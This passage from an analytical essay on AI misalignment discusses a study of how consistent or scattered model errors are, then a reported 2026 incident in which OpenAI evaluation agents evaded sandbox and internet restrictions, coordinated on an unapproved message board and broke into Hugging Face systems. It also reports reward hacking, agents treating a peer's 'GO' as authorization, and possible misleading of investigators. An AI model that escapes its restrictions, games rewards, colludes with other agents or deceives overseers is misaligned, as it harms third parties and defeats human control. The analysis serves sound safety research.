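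This makes classifying a failure as either a flawed reward or a misgeneralized goal less useful than it was for game agents. The reward can cause one part of the behavior, and generalization can determine how far it spreads. A developer can therefore fix the tests or change what the model learns from passing them dishonestly. Fixing the tests is clearly better where possible, since the inoculated model still can't be trusted to write working code.

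### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that gives a misaligned answer one time in five is a poor fit for the picture of a robot driving to the same dock every morning. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

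$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is the error in the model's average behavior, and *variance* measures how much its attempts differ from that average. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Here $i$ indexes the tasks. A value of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and variance with unpredictable failures that resemble industrial accidents.

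#### Length and size

"The Hot Mess of AI" tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so difficulty alone might have caused the greater incoherence. To check, they split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were still substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Deliberately allowing a model more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

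Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on every kind of question. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

In another experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, so every network was given the same, correct objective. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This is roughly the reverse of Soares's forecast that skills will generalize further than goals.

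Averaging $E$ attempts divides the variance by $E$ but leaves the bias unchanged. For a hypothetical model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten attempts reduces incoherence from 75 to about 23 percent. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal, and that this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

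#### Why bias is not the same as a wrong goal

The warehouse robots illustrate a problem with this conclusion. Each run in the table scores 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. All the figures are invented.

| What the robot does after the parcels move | Deliveries in 100 runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives to dock 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns in circles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
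| Drives to dock 4 in one run out of five, otherwise delivers | 80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Bias and variance don't correspond to objective failures and capability failures. When the outcome is a single yes or no, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A robot with the wrong goal and a robot that has lost its skill therefore get the same score if both fail every time. A robot that usually succeeds counts as highly incoherent, even if each of its failures is a competent trip to the wrong place. Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks by which unit tests the code passed, so a test that a model never passes counts as pure bias, even if the task is too hard for the model.

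Hägele and colleagues partly address this by dividing bias further:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first term is the average gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the second is the gap between the training objective and what the designers intended. The first term includes both goal misgeneralization and a consistent lack of skill. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, but worry that the second term would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is poor.

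The tasks also gave a misgeneralized goal little chance to appear. None separated a proxy from the intended objective as the displaced coins did, and the imitation experiment exposed its networks to only one objective. The study is good evidence that long chains of reasoning make errors less predictable, but much weaker evidence that a capable model with a wrong goal would fail to pursue it. It measures a share of the total error, and that share can rise while the number of errors falls. It does not measure how harmful a consistent error would be. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have followed.

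### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

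METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

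The agents divided up the work, shared what they found and got into systems that neither company had meant to open to them. They were far from perfectly coordinated and sometimes got in one another's way, but their behavior was much too purposeful to resemble the robot turning in circles. This was not a capability failure in any ordinary sense. It is harder to explain why they were doing it.

#### A flawed reward

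OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating as a main cause of the incident. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded agents for going beyond their tasks, as with the post with the wrong time. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. This behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Willison (2026), a software developer, had suspected before the reports came out that training on rewards was key to what went wrong.

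This explains why the agents were ready to cheat, but it explains the attack less well, because the attack gained them nothing. They had already worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym required. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a second check would examine whether they had found the answers honestly. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

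Unlike the boat in the gridworlds, which scored well on its flawed reward, these agents did a lot of work for a scorer that didn't exist. Training on flawed rewards may have taught them to satisfy whatever grades them, but they would have had to generalize that lesson to carry out this attack.

The difficulty of the tasks added to the pressure. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR reports that many of the targets can't be exploited in the required way. These unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the set but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board as they used more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that long reasoning makes errors more scattered, but here it also gave agents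 time to persist with a single project.

#### A misgeneralized goal

The agents' cooperation is the best candidate for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, where cooperating is useful. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. If so, correct feedback on teamwork produced agents that cooperated with unfamiliar agents on other tasks through an unapproved channel.

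Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as an attempt to score well on their own tasks. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their "peers".

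The feedback didn't stay correct, which makes this a less clear example of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI found that during training, agents occasionally used improvised channels even when they didn't have the official tool, and that training then reinforced this. Even if the goal first arose through misgeneralization, a flawed reward would then have reinforced it. It is also doubtful that the situation was new. OpenAI says the board took the models outside their typical training conditions, but also that the research model had trained during a period when agents were already using an earlier board.

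#### A poor grasp of what was allowed

Some evidence suggests that the agents may not have understood where their task ended. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first took this as authorization and continued. METR notes that agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

This is the weakest explanation of the incident as a whole, though. METR found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target. It also found that agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. A few declined for that reason. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, knowingly joining such an attack looks like misalignment rather than a mistake.

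A later OpenAI test supports the same conclusion. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the prompt and surrounding software that customers get. By the quick-tuning standard that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2022, the model was therefore capable of staying within its limits. But OpenAI doesn't name the model, and it had told METR that the main research model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

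The agents did hold one important false belief about the scorer. Correcting it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since they would have had no reason to investigate further. They would still have cheated by submitting the answers they had obtained dishonestly.

On the present evidence, flawed rewards best explain why the agents cheated, and misgeneralized teamwork plausibly explains why so many did it together. A poor grasp of scope explains some individual steps. This assessment relies heavily on OpenAI's account of its own training, because METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and warns that it can't rule out that the model misled its investigators.

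#### Evidence that would decide

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the training or the instructions and ran the same tasks again.

| Change | If flawed rewards were the cause | If teamwork misgeneralized | If agents misjudged their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the training runs that rewarded out-of-scope behavior | Cheating mostly disappears | Agents still help strangers | Little changes |
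| Remove the training with the official teamwork tool | Agents still cheat, mostly alone | Agents mostly stop cooperating | Little changes |
| State exactly which systems are off limits | Agents look for other ways to cheat | Agents still cooperate where they can | The attack stops |

Stating the limits is by far the easiest of these tests to run but the hardest to interpret, because a firm instruction might suppress all the behavior without showing what caused it. Removing parts of the training data is more informative. If the behavior shrank after each removal but never disappeared, both causes would have contributed.

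METR has asked for much of the access this would require. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends removing specific parts of the training data to study their influence. Searching the training data would show how often out-of-scope behavior earned a reward. Someone would still have to judge whether each of those rewards was a mistake, and OpenAI says the boundary is difficult to draw because it often wants agents to find shortcuts.
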